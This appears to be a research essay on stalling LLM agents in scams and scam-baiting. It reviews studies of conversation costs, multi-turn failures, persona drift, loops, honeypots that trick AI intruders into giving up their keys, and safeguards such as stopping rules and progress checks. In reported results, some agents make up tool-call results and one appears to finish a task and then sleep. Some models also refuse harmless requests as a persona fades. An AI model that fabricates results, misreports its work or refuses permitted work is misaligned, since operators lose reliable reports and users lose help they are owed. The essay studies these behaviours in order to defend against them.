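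Fraudsters' capacity is still limited, because each copy of an agent needs a phone line or a messaging account. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, scammers often pay $70 to $100 to set up a social media or dating profile with identity documents. Losing one of these accounts to a ban could easily cost a fraudster more than a long conversation does.

The price of a text conversation depends on how much of it the model rereads. Suppose each message has m tokens. When the agent writes its kth reply, the history contains 2k − 1 messages, so over N replies the model reads m · N² tokens of conversation, plus its system prompt each time. Assume 40 tokens per message, a prompt of 1,000 tokens, and round prices of $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written:

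- **100 replies:** The model reads 400,000 tokens of conversation and 100,000 of prompt, and writes 4,000. The total is $0.52.
- **1,000 replies:** It reads 40 million tokens of conversation and one million of prompt, and writes 40,000. The total is $41.20.
- **1,000 replies with only the last 20 messages in view:** The total falls to about $2.

A very long loop is therefore expensive only for an operator who resends the whole history and pays full price for it every time. A baiter whose bot works the same way would pay just as much.

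Herley's condition helps show how this affects the case for baiting. Attacking everyone is profitable only if the density of viable victims exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the gain from a real victim. Suppose one contact in 100 is viable and G is $2,000. The table shows how many baiters would have to join those 100 contacts to make the fraud unprofitable, and what they would cost at $0.52 per conversation. The wages and token prices are made up for illustration.

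| Who runs the fraud | Cost of a false victim (C) | Baiters needed | Baiters' bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, for five hours at $3 an hour | $15.00 | About 34 | About $18 |
| An LLM, for 100 replies | $0.52 | About 3,750 | About $1,950 |
| An LLM for 100 replies, then a specialist for an hour at $10 | $10.52 | About 91 | About $47 |

A fully automated fraud breaks even when false victims cost the fraudster as much as real ones bring in. If a baiter costs as much to run as the fraudster's agent, the defender would therefore spend almost as much as the victims lose, and could refund them for about the same money. To be worthwhile as a drain on the fraudster's money, the baiter has to be much cheaper to run. A recording like Lenny might work, at least until the fraudster's software could recognize it.

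Phone calls may favor the baiter more. Kitboga says he pays less than a cent a minute for his outgoing calls and the scammers' AI costs them much more. If he pays half a cent a minute and they pay ten cents, an hour costs him $0.30 and them $6. Connecting two of their bots to each other doubles both figures and saves him from talking. But a fraudster who limited calls to 15 minutes would lose at most $1.50 on each.

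The last row of the table is probably the most realistic for romance scams in the near future. Insiders told the researchers that senior specialists always handle the final stage, when the victim pays, because a mistake there can waste weeks of work. A baiter that stalls during the friendly weeks would then cost the fraudster only a few cents a day. It would do better to cooperate until the specialist takes over, and then start stalling with excuses such as lost glasses.

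## Do controlled tests of other agents show the same failures?

Few people have recorded an LLM fraudster being stalled, so most of the evidence on stalled LLMs has to come from agents with other jobs. Researchers have put booking agents, coding assistants, simulated students and automated hackers under similar pressures, usually one pressure at a time, and compared the results with how the same agents perform without the pressure, which nobody could do with a real fraudster. In most of these tests, however, the other party wants the agent to succeed.

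### When information arrives in pieces

A fraudster may name a bank on Monday and give half an account number on Thursday. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how this kind of delay affects 15 LLMs. They split 600 requests into short pieces. The requests covered six kinds of task, including writing Python functions, querying databases and solving school math problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for the snowball fight, then gives at most one more fact per message.

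Each model tried each request ten times whole, ten times split across separate messages, and ten times with all the pieces listed in one message. Scores were 39% lower on average when the pieces arrived separately than when the request was whole. When the pieces were listed in one message, the models scored 95% as high as they did on the whole request, so the rewording did little harm.

The models mostly became less consistent. Laban and colleagues used the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on a request as its best case and the 10th percentile as its worst. The best case fell by 16%, while the gap between best and worst more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before answering, did no better than the rest. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into two pieces was enough to cause this inconsistency.

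One cause seems to be that models guess missing facts, commit to an answer too early, and then rely on it too much when the real facts arrive. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (September 2026), Li, Li and colleagues tested how much a model's own earlier replies contribute. They replayed finished conversations with the same user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, which raised the success rate by 5.6 percentage points.

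Of 157 failed conversations on these tasks, 76 succeeded in at least one replay with a single reply replaced. Some of these successes were probably luck, because Li and colleagues tried about six replacements per conversation. When they reran 60 of the most influential replacements, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times.

This is the closest match in these tests to the baiter that drifts into friendly chat and keeps chatting because it follows the pattern of its own past messages. But earlier replies can also help, since DeepSeek V3.2 did clearly worse without them.

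Li and colleagues also compared newer and older models on the same requests:

| Model | Points lost when the request came in pieces (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Luna's loss of 13.7 is in points and the earlier 39% is a relative drop, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. The newer test also seems milder, since GPT-4o lost about 28 points in the 2025 study and only 19 in the newer one. Within the newer test, Luna's loss is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a similarly modest improvement from Laban's update, where the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some of the newer models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

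Giving a model documents to search doesn't remove the problem either. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that performance dropped with every search method tested, and its comparisons suggest that a strong model can lose its whole advantage over a weaker one.

There is some dispute about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are capable enough but misread what the user wants. If they are right, guessing better what ordinary users want could fix much of the problem for them. Better guessing might not help a baiter or a fraudster's agent, because the opponent hides his intentions on purpose.

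In Laban's experiments, the simulated user reveals every fact by the end of the conversation, unless the model finds the right answer first and the conversation stops. A person who is stalling would withhold the last fact, so these experiments can't show how long a model would wait for it.

### When users wander off the subject or get angry

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, simulated users who are harder to deal with. Five LLMs acted as service agents, and another LLM played the customer. The agents booked hotels, restaurants, trains and taxis in 89 scenarios and handled airline and retail requests in another 157. An agent succeeded only if the company's database ended up in exactly the right state. Each agent tried each scenario four times, with at most 30 steps per attempt.

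The difficult customers behaved in one of four ways. They chatted about unrelated things and complained if the agent ignored them, sent very short or unfinished messages, asked for services that didn't exist, or became angry about failures and delays. Averaging the published results over both sets of scenarios gives these relative drops in success:

| Customer's behavior | Five models, average | GPT-4.1-mini, bookings | GPT-4.1-mini, airline and retail |
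|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated chat | 29% | 4% | 13% |
| Short or unfinished messages | 18% | 5% | Under 1% |
| Requests for unavailable services | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Anger | 11% | 2% | 1% |

Unrelated chat did the most damage because agents more often failed to make any booking. This is redirection, as when the bot describes the daughter's wedding and never returns to the account number. But agents could also fail by ignoring the chat, as a baiter does when it answers small talk with yet another request. GPT-4.1-nano, the weakest model, drew the most complaints for ignoring chat. The complaints used up its steps, and its booking success rate fell from 23.6% to 9.8%.

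All five models apologized much more often to angry customers. The apologies used up steps without getting anything done, and the delay could make the customers even angrier. When customers asked for impossible things, several models kept looking up instructions they had already read, and the larger Qwen3 model more often made up the results of tool calls it hadn't made.

A real fraudster can combine these behaviors. When Shim and colleagues combined two at a time, even GPT-4.1-mini's success rate at bookings fell from 92.7% to between 76% and 86%. The worst combination was unrelated chat with unfinished messages.

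They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on successful conversations with cooperative customers. It succeeded with 91.6% of cooperative customers but only 61.2% of those who asked for unavailable services. Adding conversations with difficult customers to the training data raised its success rate with the latter group to 85.7%. This is better evidence than anything in the baiting record that conversations unlike the training data cause failures.

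None of these customers was really stalling, because the researchers reran any conversation in which the customer hadn't given the agent everything it needed. They also left out eight airline and retail scenarios in which the agent should have transferred the customer to a human, because agents transferred difficult customers far too readily. The scores therefore measure how well agents complete a possible task with an irritating person, not whether they can recognize an impossible task and stop.

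All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may well overstate the problem for current models. Some of the newer models in Squire's study gave in to a stubborn buyer instead of getting stuck, and a stalling party could exploit either failure.

### When a persona fades

An LLM can gradually drift from its persona in a long conversation even if nobody attacks it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself. That model is now very old, but the problem has persisted through several generations of models.

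In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (September 2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6. Each model played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. In each of 1,200 conversations, the student and the friend wrote 14 messages each. After every four messages, four LLM judges rated how strongly the student's latest messages showed 18 ADHD symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54.

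In the 200 conversations where the model got no reminder of its persona, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first rating to 7.6 at the last. About 40% of that drop came between the fourth and eighth messages. The researchers tried five kinds of reminder in the other conversations, and all five slowed the decline without stopping it.

Some of the drop of nearly three-quarters in 14 replies may be normal, so it may overstate the problem for a baiter that has to keep up a persona for a month. A real student who has already told a friend about losing her homework and daydreaming in class has less reason to bring it up again, and the study has no human students for comparison. The judges also rated each stretch of conversation separately, so a student who moved on to calmer topics would have scored lower.

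In conversations of more than 100 rounds, Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models playing a character also became more likely to refuse harmful requests as the character faded. In the interview-style conversations, the models refused more harmless requests too. Gemma 3, playing a fictional character, gave advice on staging a massacre for a television show when asked at the start but refused after 102 rounds. A scam conversation is full of requests that look harmful, so a baiter could plausibly become more likely to refuse or accuse the fraudster as the weeks pass, even if its early messages were perfect.

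This is similar to the 2023 baiters' sudden announcements that they were AI, but slower and probably less dangerous. A lonely widow can gradually sound less lonely without revealing that she is a program. A fraudster is more likely to notice if her stated job or city changes, but the ADHD study didn't measure changes of that kind. No one in that study tried to expose the student, either. Chatterbox's personas did face people who tried to expose them, but staff helped the personas respond.

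### When agents repeat themselves or waste computation

*Breaking Agents* (2024) described repeating the same commands as one of the most common ways agents fail without interference, and showed that an attacker could cause it deliberately. Large models have since become much better at avoiding the simplest form of this failure. *TIDE* (2026) used five test environments to measure how often agents repeated actions that had already failed. The small Qwen3-4B had a loop rate of 32% in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through the ice. Larger models in the same family looped less, and the biggest DeepSeek and Gemini models hardly ever looped.

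In these environments, an agent can see when an action has failed. A stalling party makes failure look like progress, so an agent that never repeats a failed action might still believe a fifth promise to send the account number that night.

Conversational loops still occur in more realistic settings. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) gave agents access to email, files and the chat service Discord, and found that they could get caught in conversations that consumed resources. Harmless requests also led them to start background processes with no stopping condition.

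A better model won't necessarily fix this, because the surrounding software often determines whether a loop ends. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) examines agents whose limits on steps, retries or time are missing or don't cover the part that repeats. For example, a limit on how often an agent may retry one tool won't stop two agents from passing the same task back and forth. The 2023 email baiters that kept answering autoresponders had the same weakness.

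An agent can also waste a great deal of computation while appearing to work normally. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) tested agents that used a tool controlled by an attacker. The agents usually still finished their tasks correctly, but they used far more tokens. In the most extreme case, Mistral-Large used 57,255 tokens instead of 87, or 658 times as many. At $5 per million tokens, that task would still cost only about 29 cents. The result matters more for monitoring, because an operator who checked only the final answers would see nothing wrong. Someone who reads only a baiter's polite replies could miss a month without progress in the same way, although the agents in this test did reach their goal.

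### When the target is a decoy

Honeypots are the closest parallel to scam-baiting, because their builders want intruders to waste time. A honeypot is a fake computer, service or password with no legitimate use, so anyone who accesses it is probably an intruder. Some intruders are now LLM agents that look for weaknesses on their own.

In October 2026, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, tested eight such programs, each with two LLMs, on a website with one real weakness and one decoy. Each pairing got three runs under each defense, or 48 runs per defense:

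| Defense | Runs that broke into the real target | Runs that gave away the intruder's own secret key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | Not applicable |
| Decoy with a fixed response | 44 | 0 |
| Decoy that changed its responses and asked for the key after three exchanges | 43 | 5 |
| Decoy that adapted to the intruder's behavior | 38 | 9 |

The fixed decoy rarely stopped intruders, but it increased the time and tokens they used. The adaptive decoy stopped more intruders but didn't consistently increase either, because it was built to redirect them rather than keep them busy.

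Results varied widely between the programs. Two programs running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for five of the eight break-ins that the adaptive decoy prevented. Two others, running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, broke into the real target every time, and the models identified the request for their key as a trap. With only three runs per pairing, the exact rates are very uncertain, but the better models clearly handled this kind of deception well.

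An intruder that has found something useful may never look at a decoy. In *Optional Traps* (November 2026), Ghifiardi gave a 9.7-billion-parameter model a fake records system with a real leaked password and several decoys. The model ignored the decoys and took the records in six requests, though Ghifiardi ran each of the two decoy setups only once. In a larger test with a smaller model, Ghifiardi replaced the leaked password with a fake one, and the model used it in 19 of 20 sessions.

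This suggests that a decoy works best when the agent has no better option. A fraudster's agent that handles many victims could switch to another, but a copy that sees only its conversation with the baiter has no alternative to compare it with.

Ghifiardi also recorded agents that kept trying long after they should have stopped. In one trial with several agents, all 90 requests for the records went to an address that didn't exist. Three agents that had used the fake password lost their access and then made a total of 58 more requests, all of which the system refused. This resembles a fraudster asking for the same card number over and over. However, these were small models, and the *TIDE* results suggest that larger ones would have done better.

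An agent is also more likely to notice a trap if it has been told to look for one. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that an intruder called Rouxii correctly identified common honeypots 97% of the time when its prompt listed clues, and 19% without them. The volunteers who texted an LLM for a week also spotted it far more often once they knew to look. A fraudster's agent might therefore catch far more baiters if he warned it about them and listed their habits.

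An agent that suspects a trap can also decide to leave. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that a fixed script may keep attacking a decoy once it has selected it, while an LLM agent can reconsider whether to spend more of its budget on the target.

An intruder can often check what it has obtained, for example by trying a password to see whether it opens the records. This gives it a big advantage over a fraudster's agent, which has only the baiter's word that the payment is on its way.

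### Why long tasks don't settle the question

All these failures should be weighed against agents' ability to complete very long tasks. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers record how long human experts take to do various tasks, then estimate how likely a model is to complete a task of each length. The model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

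Agents have improved so quickly that the original test is no longer adequate. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, the tasks used in its first calculations mostly took people eight hours or less.

This is strong evidence that LLM agents don't inevitably lose their goal or fall into loops after a few dozen steps. A model can't finish work that takes a skilled person three or four days if it forgets what it is doing or repeats every failed command. So when a current model drifts in a baiting conversation, the length of the conversation probably isn't the whole explanation.

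But the 27 hours measure how long the work takes a person, not how long a model can deal with an uncooperative person. The main difference is the feedback. When an agent writes a program, it can run it and get error messages that aren't meant to mislead it. A baiter fakes progress to keep the agent busy, for example by saying it has found the card and just needs its glasses.

Models may also have improved most on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* notes that these tasks are natural targets for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The smaller losses on Python in Laban's update would fit this pattern. An agent usually can't check whether a person means to keep a promise until the deadline has passed, and by then the person has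 a new excuse.

The tasks also have solutions, since METR times human experts completing them. An agent that meets an obstacle on such a task is usually right to try again because a solution exists, but trying again is a mistake when dealing with someone who never intends to pay. Training on long solvable tasks could even make an agent easier to stall, if it learns that persistence nearly always works. As far as these experiments show, nobody has tested this.

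Finally, a success rate is an average over tasks that weren't chosen to exploit a particular agent's weaknesses. Suppose an agent sees through 19 of every 20 kinds of excuse. It does very well against excuses picked at random, but a baiter who discovers a kind that fools it can use it every day, and an operator with thousands of bots can have all of them use it.

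## Which safeguards help an agent that is being stalled?

No model will recognize every excuse as stalling, so an operator needs safeguards that work when the model fails to. Most are ordinary software outside the model. Researchers have tested several, but rarely against deliberate stalling.

| Safeguard | Tested or inferred? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory outside the model | Tested only as part of whole systems | May store a false claim as a fact |
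| Supplied time and channel | Time tested in simulated negotiations; channel inferred from deployments | A visible deadline may encourage concessions |
| Constrained output | Inferred from builders' reports | Controls the form of a reply, not its content |
| Choice among several replies | Tested on recorded and synthetic conversations | More computation, and unreliable scores |
| Detection of repetition | Exact repeats used in coding agents; repeated meaning inferred | Misses new excuses |
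| Human checkpoints | Used in deployments, but not compared with having none | Staff time |
| Limits on turns and spending | Inferred from agents that lacked them | Cuts off some long but useful conversations |
| Stopping rule | Tested on recorded sales calls | Abandons some genuine customers |

### Memory, time and the form of a reply

Software can keep a record of what the agent has asked for and what it has received. Puppeteer's state machines do this, but its user study changed both the record-keeping and the schedule of requests at once, so we can't tell how much the record helped.

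The record should separate what the other party has said from what someone has checked. Puppeteer didn't do this, so it counted a false phone number as progress. Stalling is much easier to see in a record that lists five promises to pay in one column and no payments in the next than in forty friendly messages.

The evidence for telling an agent the time is better. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) describes having the host software add a note such as "2 minutes passed" to each message. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of LLMs negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. When GPT-5.1-chat-latest was told the time limit only at the start, it reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When it was also given the remaining time at every turn, it reached one in 32%. With a limit on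 turns instead of minutes, it nearly always reached a deal, so a lack of bargaining skill doesn't explain its failures. It may also have been able to track time without a clock. When the researchers later told it to estimate the remaining time itself, it reached a deal in 36% of negotiations, compared with 24% with the countdown and 2% with neither. The same instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini.

The countdown significantly improved results for only five of the ten model configurations, and for GPT-5.1-chat-latest a plain reminder to act with urgency worked better. Some of the countdown's benefit therefore probably came from the pressure to act quickly rather than from knowing how much time was left.

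The pressure of a countdown could hurt an agent that is being stalled. With the countdown, the odds that GPT-5.1-chat-latest accepted an offer of the same value were more than six times higher. This is useful when both sides want a deal, but a staller can wait for the agent to give in. It may be safer to show the agent how much time has passed and have the software enforce the deadline, though Sehgal and colleagues didn't test this.

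Current agents still rely on being given the time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long a finished task had taken them. Without time cues, the typical error grew fivefold for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.5-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.9-fold for Claude Fable 5.1.

There is less evidence that supplying the channel or constraining the output helps. Chatterbox does both but reports no error rates, and a fixed output format can't stop a model from believing another promise after many earlier ones.

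### Choosing among several replies

An agent can also write several replies and let software pick one. *AI-in-the-Loop* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues) describes a system that watches a person's messages for signs of a scam and, with the person's consent, takes over the conversation as a baiter. Because it continues a real person's conversation, it could leak real personal information. To keep messages private, the system uses federated learning, in which each device trains on its own conversations and shares only the changes to the model.

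The model writes five candidate replies, and the software scores each one:

f = α · log(1 + E) − γ · H²

E is how likely the reply is to keep the fraudster talking, and H is the risk of harm, such as revealing a bank account. Both run from 0 to 1, and α and γ set their weights. Squaring H makes a large risk count for much more than a small one. The software also discards any reply with H above 0.4, whatever its score.

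The cut-off matters more than the formula. Hossain and colleagues illustrate the formula with α = 1 and γ = 5, but their experiments used α = 2 and γ = 1. Recalculating their four examples with the weights from the experiments (and the base-ten logarithm they used to choose them) gives:

| Reply | E | H | Score in the illustration | Score with the experiments' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for another explanation | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
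| Offers to resend part of a bank account number | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.61 | 0.31 |
| "Hmm, not sure" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Gives a full social security number | 0.2 | 0.8 | −3.02 | −0.48 |

With the weights used in the experiments, the reply that offers the bank details scores higher than the harmless but dull one. Only the cut-off at 0.4 prevents the software from choosing to offer the details.

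Hossain and colleagues compared four guard models, which are LLMs trained to judge whether text is safe. They trained these further to write baiting replies, then ran them on recorded conversations and counted the turns before a reply crossed the safety limit:

| Guard model | Turns within the limit | Engagement score | Personal-information risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 7 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
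| LlamaGuard 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| MD-Judge | 9 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The paper concludes that stricter moderation settings leak less personal information but shorten engagement. The table fits this pattern, but it compares four models rather than one model at several levels of strictness. MD-Judge also had a lower risk score than LlamaGuard 2 and lasted as long, so lower risk doesn't always mean shorter engagement.

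The risk scores are doubtful. LLMs assigned them, so a high score may mean that the judging model was stricter, not that the baiter leaked more. Two of the averages are above 0.4, although the software was supposed to discard replies with scores that high. In the federated experiments, which started from MD-Judge, the reported risk never exceeded 0.0085, about a seventieth of the 0.57 in the table, so the two figures can hardly be on the same scale.

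The fraudsters' messages had also been recorded earlier and couldn't change in response to the new replies, so the study can't show whether a fraudster would have stayed longer with one guard model than with another.

An agent that is being stalled could use the same method with different scores. Software could give higher scores to replies that ask for something that can be checked, and reject replies that give something away in return for another promise. Nobody has tested this version.

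### Catching repeated words and repeated meaning

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as an agent making the same tool call and getting the same result. In one example, an agent counting servers ran the same search three times and got the same server each time, because it never marked the server as visited. A repeated call that brings a new result doesn't count as a loop, which sensibly lets an agent check twice whether a file has arrived.

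Exact repeats are easy to detect. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reduces each tool call to a short code and compares it with the codes of the last 20 calls. This catches a stuck agent within three repetitions, and the user can then allow the action or break the loop. The builders added the detector because their earlier step limits took effect too late.

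A staller can easily avoid *DeLoop*'s detector by giving a new excuse each time. If the agent asks for a form twice, the staller can say first that the printer is broken and then that the dog is ill. This isn't a loop by *DeLoop*'s definition because each result is new.

Comparing meanings should help an agent detect stalling, but this depends on what the software compares. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests turning recent actions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and raising an alarm when two in a row have a similarity above 0.95. Two different excuses, such as a broken printer and an ill dog, would probably score far lower and not trigger the alarm. Zhan and colleagues found the same weakness in a standard similarity score.

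Labeling what each message does would probably work better. Both excuses would then get the label "promises the form later", and software could count how often that label appears without the form arriving. A classifier would have to assign the labels, and its mistakes would cause missed loops and false alarms.

The guide also lists ways to recover: the software can tell the model to try something else, block the repeated action, go back to an earlier point or hand the partial result to a person. Telling the model to try something else is the easiest, but in a conversation the agent may just make the same request more politely. Blocking the request at least forces it to do something different.

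### People and hard limits

A human checkpoint requires a person to approve a message or action. It makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending money, revealing personal details or accepting worse terms. Checking every message, as staff did in the email deployment, can take as much labor as the stalling wastes.

Hossain and colleagues' system shows how easily a checkpoint can prompt the user too often. When the scam score rises above one threshold or falls below another, the system prompts the user to end the conversation, continue it or report it. But both thresholds are 0.7. If those values are taken literally, the prompt would appear after almost every message, and a user who sees it thirty times may well stop reading it. Hossain and colleagues didn't test this checkpoint.

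Limits on turns and spending work without anyone monitoring the agent. *When Agents Do Not Stop* reports a search of the code of 6,549 agent projects, which confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit in 47 projects. Fourteen of the loops were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In 26 of the loops, stopping depended on the model's own output.

That is fewer than 1% of projects, but the search covered only loops visible in the code. It excluded agents that keep running without meaningful progress, the behavior a staller causes. The researchers advise developers to limit turns, retries and the size of the message history, and not to rely on the model to stop itself.

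An instruction in the prompt isn't a reliable limit either. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs and Claude Fable 5.1 in only 4%. Fable usually ran over the shortest requested times and stopped short of the longest. An agent that finishes on time may not have worked throughout, because in 14 of 158 reviewed runs Astra appeared to finish the task and then slept.

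An operator also should not raise a limit just because the agent expects to succeed soon. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *BAGEN* that five frontier agents were consistently too optimistic about their remaining budgets. The agents kept using their budgets on tasks that were unlikely to succeed instead of warning the user, and a staller would encourage this optimism.

A hard limit can end long tasks too early. The guide's example limit of 25 steps would have ended most of Chatterbox's conversations that moved to WhatsApp. The limit also applies to each conversation separately, so a baiter with a thousand accounts could use it up a thousand times. An operator would also need a limit on total spending.

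### When is another turn worth its cost?

A stopping rule is a condition under which an agent ends a conversation or hands it to a person. The best-tested example comes from telephone sales. Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer (2025), in *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations*, studied 11,627 calls in which a European phone company offered its customers an electricity contract. 5.5% of calls ended in a sale, and failed calls took up 82% of the time.

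They set the cost of waiting at what the salesperson could have earned on other calls:

Cost of waiting = (success rate / average call length) × time until the next decision

The average call lasted 195 seconds, so staying on a call for another 30 seconds meant giving up about 0.0085 of a sale. The researchers determined in hindsight the best time to end each past call, then trained GPT-4.1 to make the same decision from the transcript up to that point.

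On 2,438 other calls, a version that could quit after 60 or 90 seconds cut total call time by 36%. It kept 128 of the 132 sales, according to the detailed results (130 in the introduction). A version that could also quit after 30 seconds cut call time by 54%. Manzoor and colleagues estimate that this version would raise sales by 37% if staff spent the saved time on new calls.

The faster version seems to have lost about 22 of the original 132 sales, compared with four for the slower version. By the paper's formula, saving 54% of the time should produce about 71 new sales. A 37% rise in sales means a total of about 181, so only about 110 of the original sales can have remained. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the agent preserved nearly all sales. The company would still gain overall, but about 22 willing customers would have had their calls cut short.

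The calls were with ordinary customers, many of whom said they weren't interested. A staller sounds interested, so a model trained on such calls could easily mistake one for a good prospect.

The basic rule is simple. If p is the chance that the next turn succeeds, V is the value of success and c is the cost of a turn, the agent should continue while:

p · V > c

The numbers in this example are made up. A company's agent needs a signed form, which is worth $20, and each message costs $0.50 in computation, fees and lost opportunities. Nine in ten customers are genuine and have a 20% chance of sending the form after any given message. The tenth is a staller who never sends it. After n messages without a form, the odds that the customer is genuine are 9 × 0.8ⁿ to 1, and p, the chance that the next message gets the form, is 20% of the probability that the customer is genuine.

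| Messages without a form | Chance the customer is genuine | Chance the next message works | Expected value of the next message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 18.0% | $3.60 |
| 5 | 75% | 14.9% | $2.99 |
| 10 | 49% | 9.8% | $1.97 |
| 15 | 24% | 4.8% | $0.96 |
| 18 | 14% | 2.8% | $0.56 |
| 19 | 11% | 2.3% | $0.46 |

The agent should stop after 19 messages, when another one is worth less than it costs. Looking only one turn ahead works here because p falls after every failure. The same rule would be bad for a baiter in a romance scam, where the fraudster may reveal an account only after weeks of chat. That baiter would have to compare its chance of eventual success with the expected cost of the whole remaining conversation.

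The rule also depends on a good estimate of p. *CaRT* (2025), which trains agents to recognize when they have enough information, makes the same point about stopping in general. Given the optimism that Lin and colleagues found, an operator would do better to estimate p from the outcomes of past conversations than to ask the agent for it.

### What if the other party fakes progress?

A staller can keep this agent going forever by writing something like "I've found the form, I just need to sign it" in every third message. The agent has learned from past customers that genuine ones are twice as likely as stallers to write this, so each such message doubles the odds it assigns to the customer being genuine. Three messages without a form multiply those odds by 0.8³, or 0.512, but one encouraging line among them brings the factor back up to 1.024.

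The agent calculates the odds correctly, but from outdated evidence. The line was informative only while stallers rarely used it. Once they learn that it works, they can send it as often as genuine customers do, and it should then no longer change the odds.

A progress check, meaning a test outside the model's own reply of whether the conversation has moved closer to the goal, should therefore use a signal that is costly to fake. In this example, doubling the odds gives the staller about three more turns. If each wasted turn is worth $0.50 to the staller, faking the signal is worthwhile whenever it costs less than about $1.55. The signal must also cost genuine customers little, or the check will drive them away.

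A payment that has arrived in the company's account meets this standard, and so does a signed form that matches the customer's records. A screenshot of a payment doesn't, because anyone can edit one. For a baiter, an account confirmed by a bank is much better evidence than a phone number, because the fraudster may lose the account by revealing it.

A staller can also allow real progress but slow it down, such as by giving one line of an address each week, or offer harmless details like those that kept the fraudster's score positive in *Game of Phones*. A progress check should count only steps that the goal requires. Each of these steps should give the agent a limited number of extra turns, within an overall limit that never resets.

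### Slow customers who look like stallers

An agent that stops too readily will abandon people who are slow, confused or elderly. Suppose some genuine customers in the example have only a 5% chance of sending the form after each message, perhaps because they need a relative's help. When the agent gave up after 19 messages, 38% of them would still be trying, compared with 1.4% of the quicker customers. Abandoning them would also be a financial mistake for the company, because another message to a customer known to be slow is worth $1 and costs $0.50.

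Telling the agent about slow customers helps little. If 75 people in 100 are quick, 15 are slow and 10 are stallers, the rule ends the conversation after 21 messages instead of 19. At that point, about five slow customers would still be waiting, along with the 10 stallers and perhaps one quick customer. More than a third of the people the agent gave up on would be genuine customers, so it would be wrong to accuse everyone in that group of wasting its time.

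Judging people by how they talk would make this worse. Lenny and Daisy sound like confused old people, and a detector trained on such baiters might learn to flag people who really are old and confused. Software already makes similar mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, MD-Judge wrongly flagged 0 to 32% of genuine conversations as scams, depending on the dataset, and the original LlamaGuard flagged 70 to 95%.

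The company can reduce the harm by letting customers easily resume a conversation the agent has ended. The agent could stop replying but save the customer's place, leave a link to the form and give a phone number for reaching a person. A slow customer could then finish next week at almost no cost to the company, while a staller would get no more replies.

### A test for any agent

To compare these safeguards, researchers could give every agent the same task with four kinds of partner. The simulated customers built by Shim and colleagues would be a good starting point, but they always gave the agent everything it needed. The new test would pair each partner who can eventually succeed with one who never will, so that it could score both kinds of mistake:

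| Partner | Possible version | Impossible version |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Sends the form when asked | Explains immediately that there is no form |
| Delaying | Makes excuses, then sends it after 30 messages | Always has another excuse |
| Looping | Repeats a question until the agent answers it clearly, then sends the form | Repeats the question whatever the answer |
| Redirecting | Sends the form once the agent has returned to it three times | Always changes the subject |

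The agent would get six scores:

| Score | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Verified progress per turn | Required steps that software has confirmed ÷ the agent's turns |
| Cost | Tokens, fees and staff time per completed task |
| Concessions | Value of the terms, money or information given up without a verified step in return |
| Recovery after redirection | Share of changes of subject after which the agent returns to its goal within three replies |
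| Correct exits | Share of impossible conversations that the agent ends, and how soon |
| Mistaken exits | Share of possible conversations that the agent ends too early |

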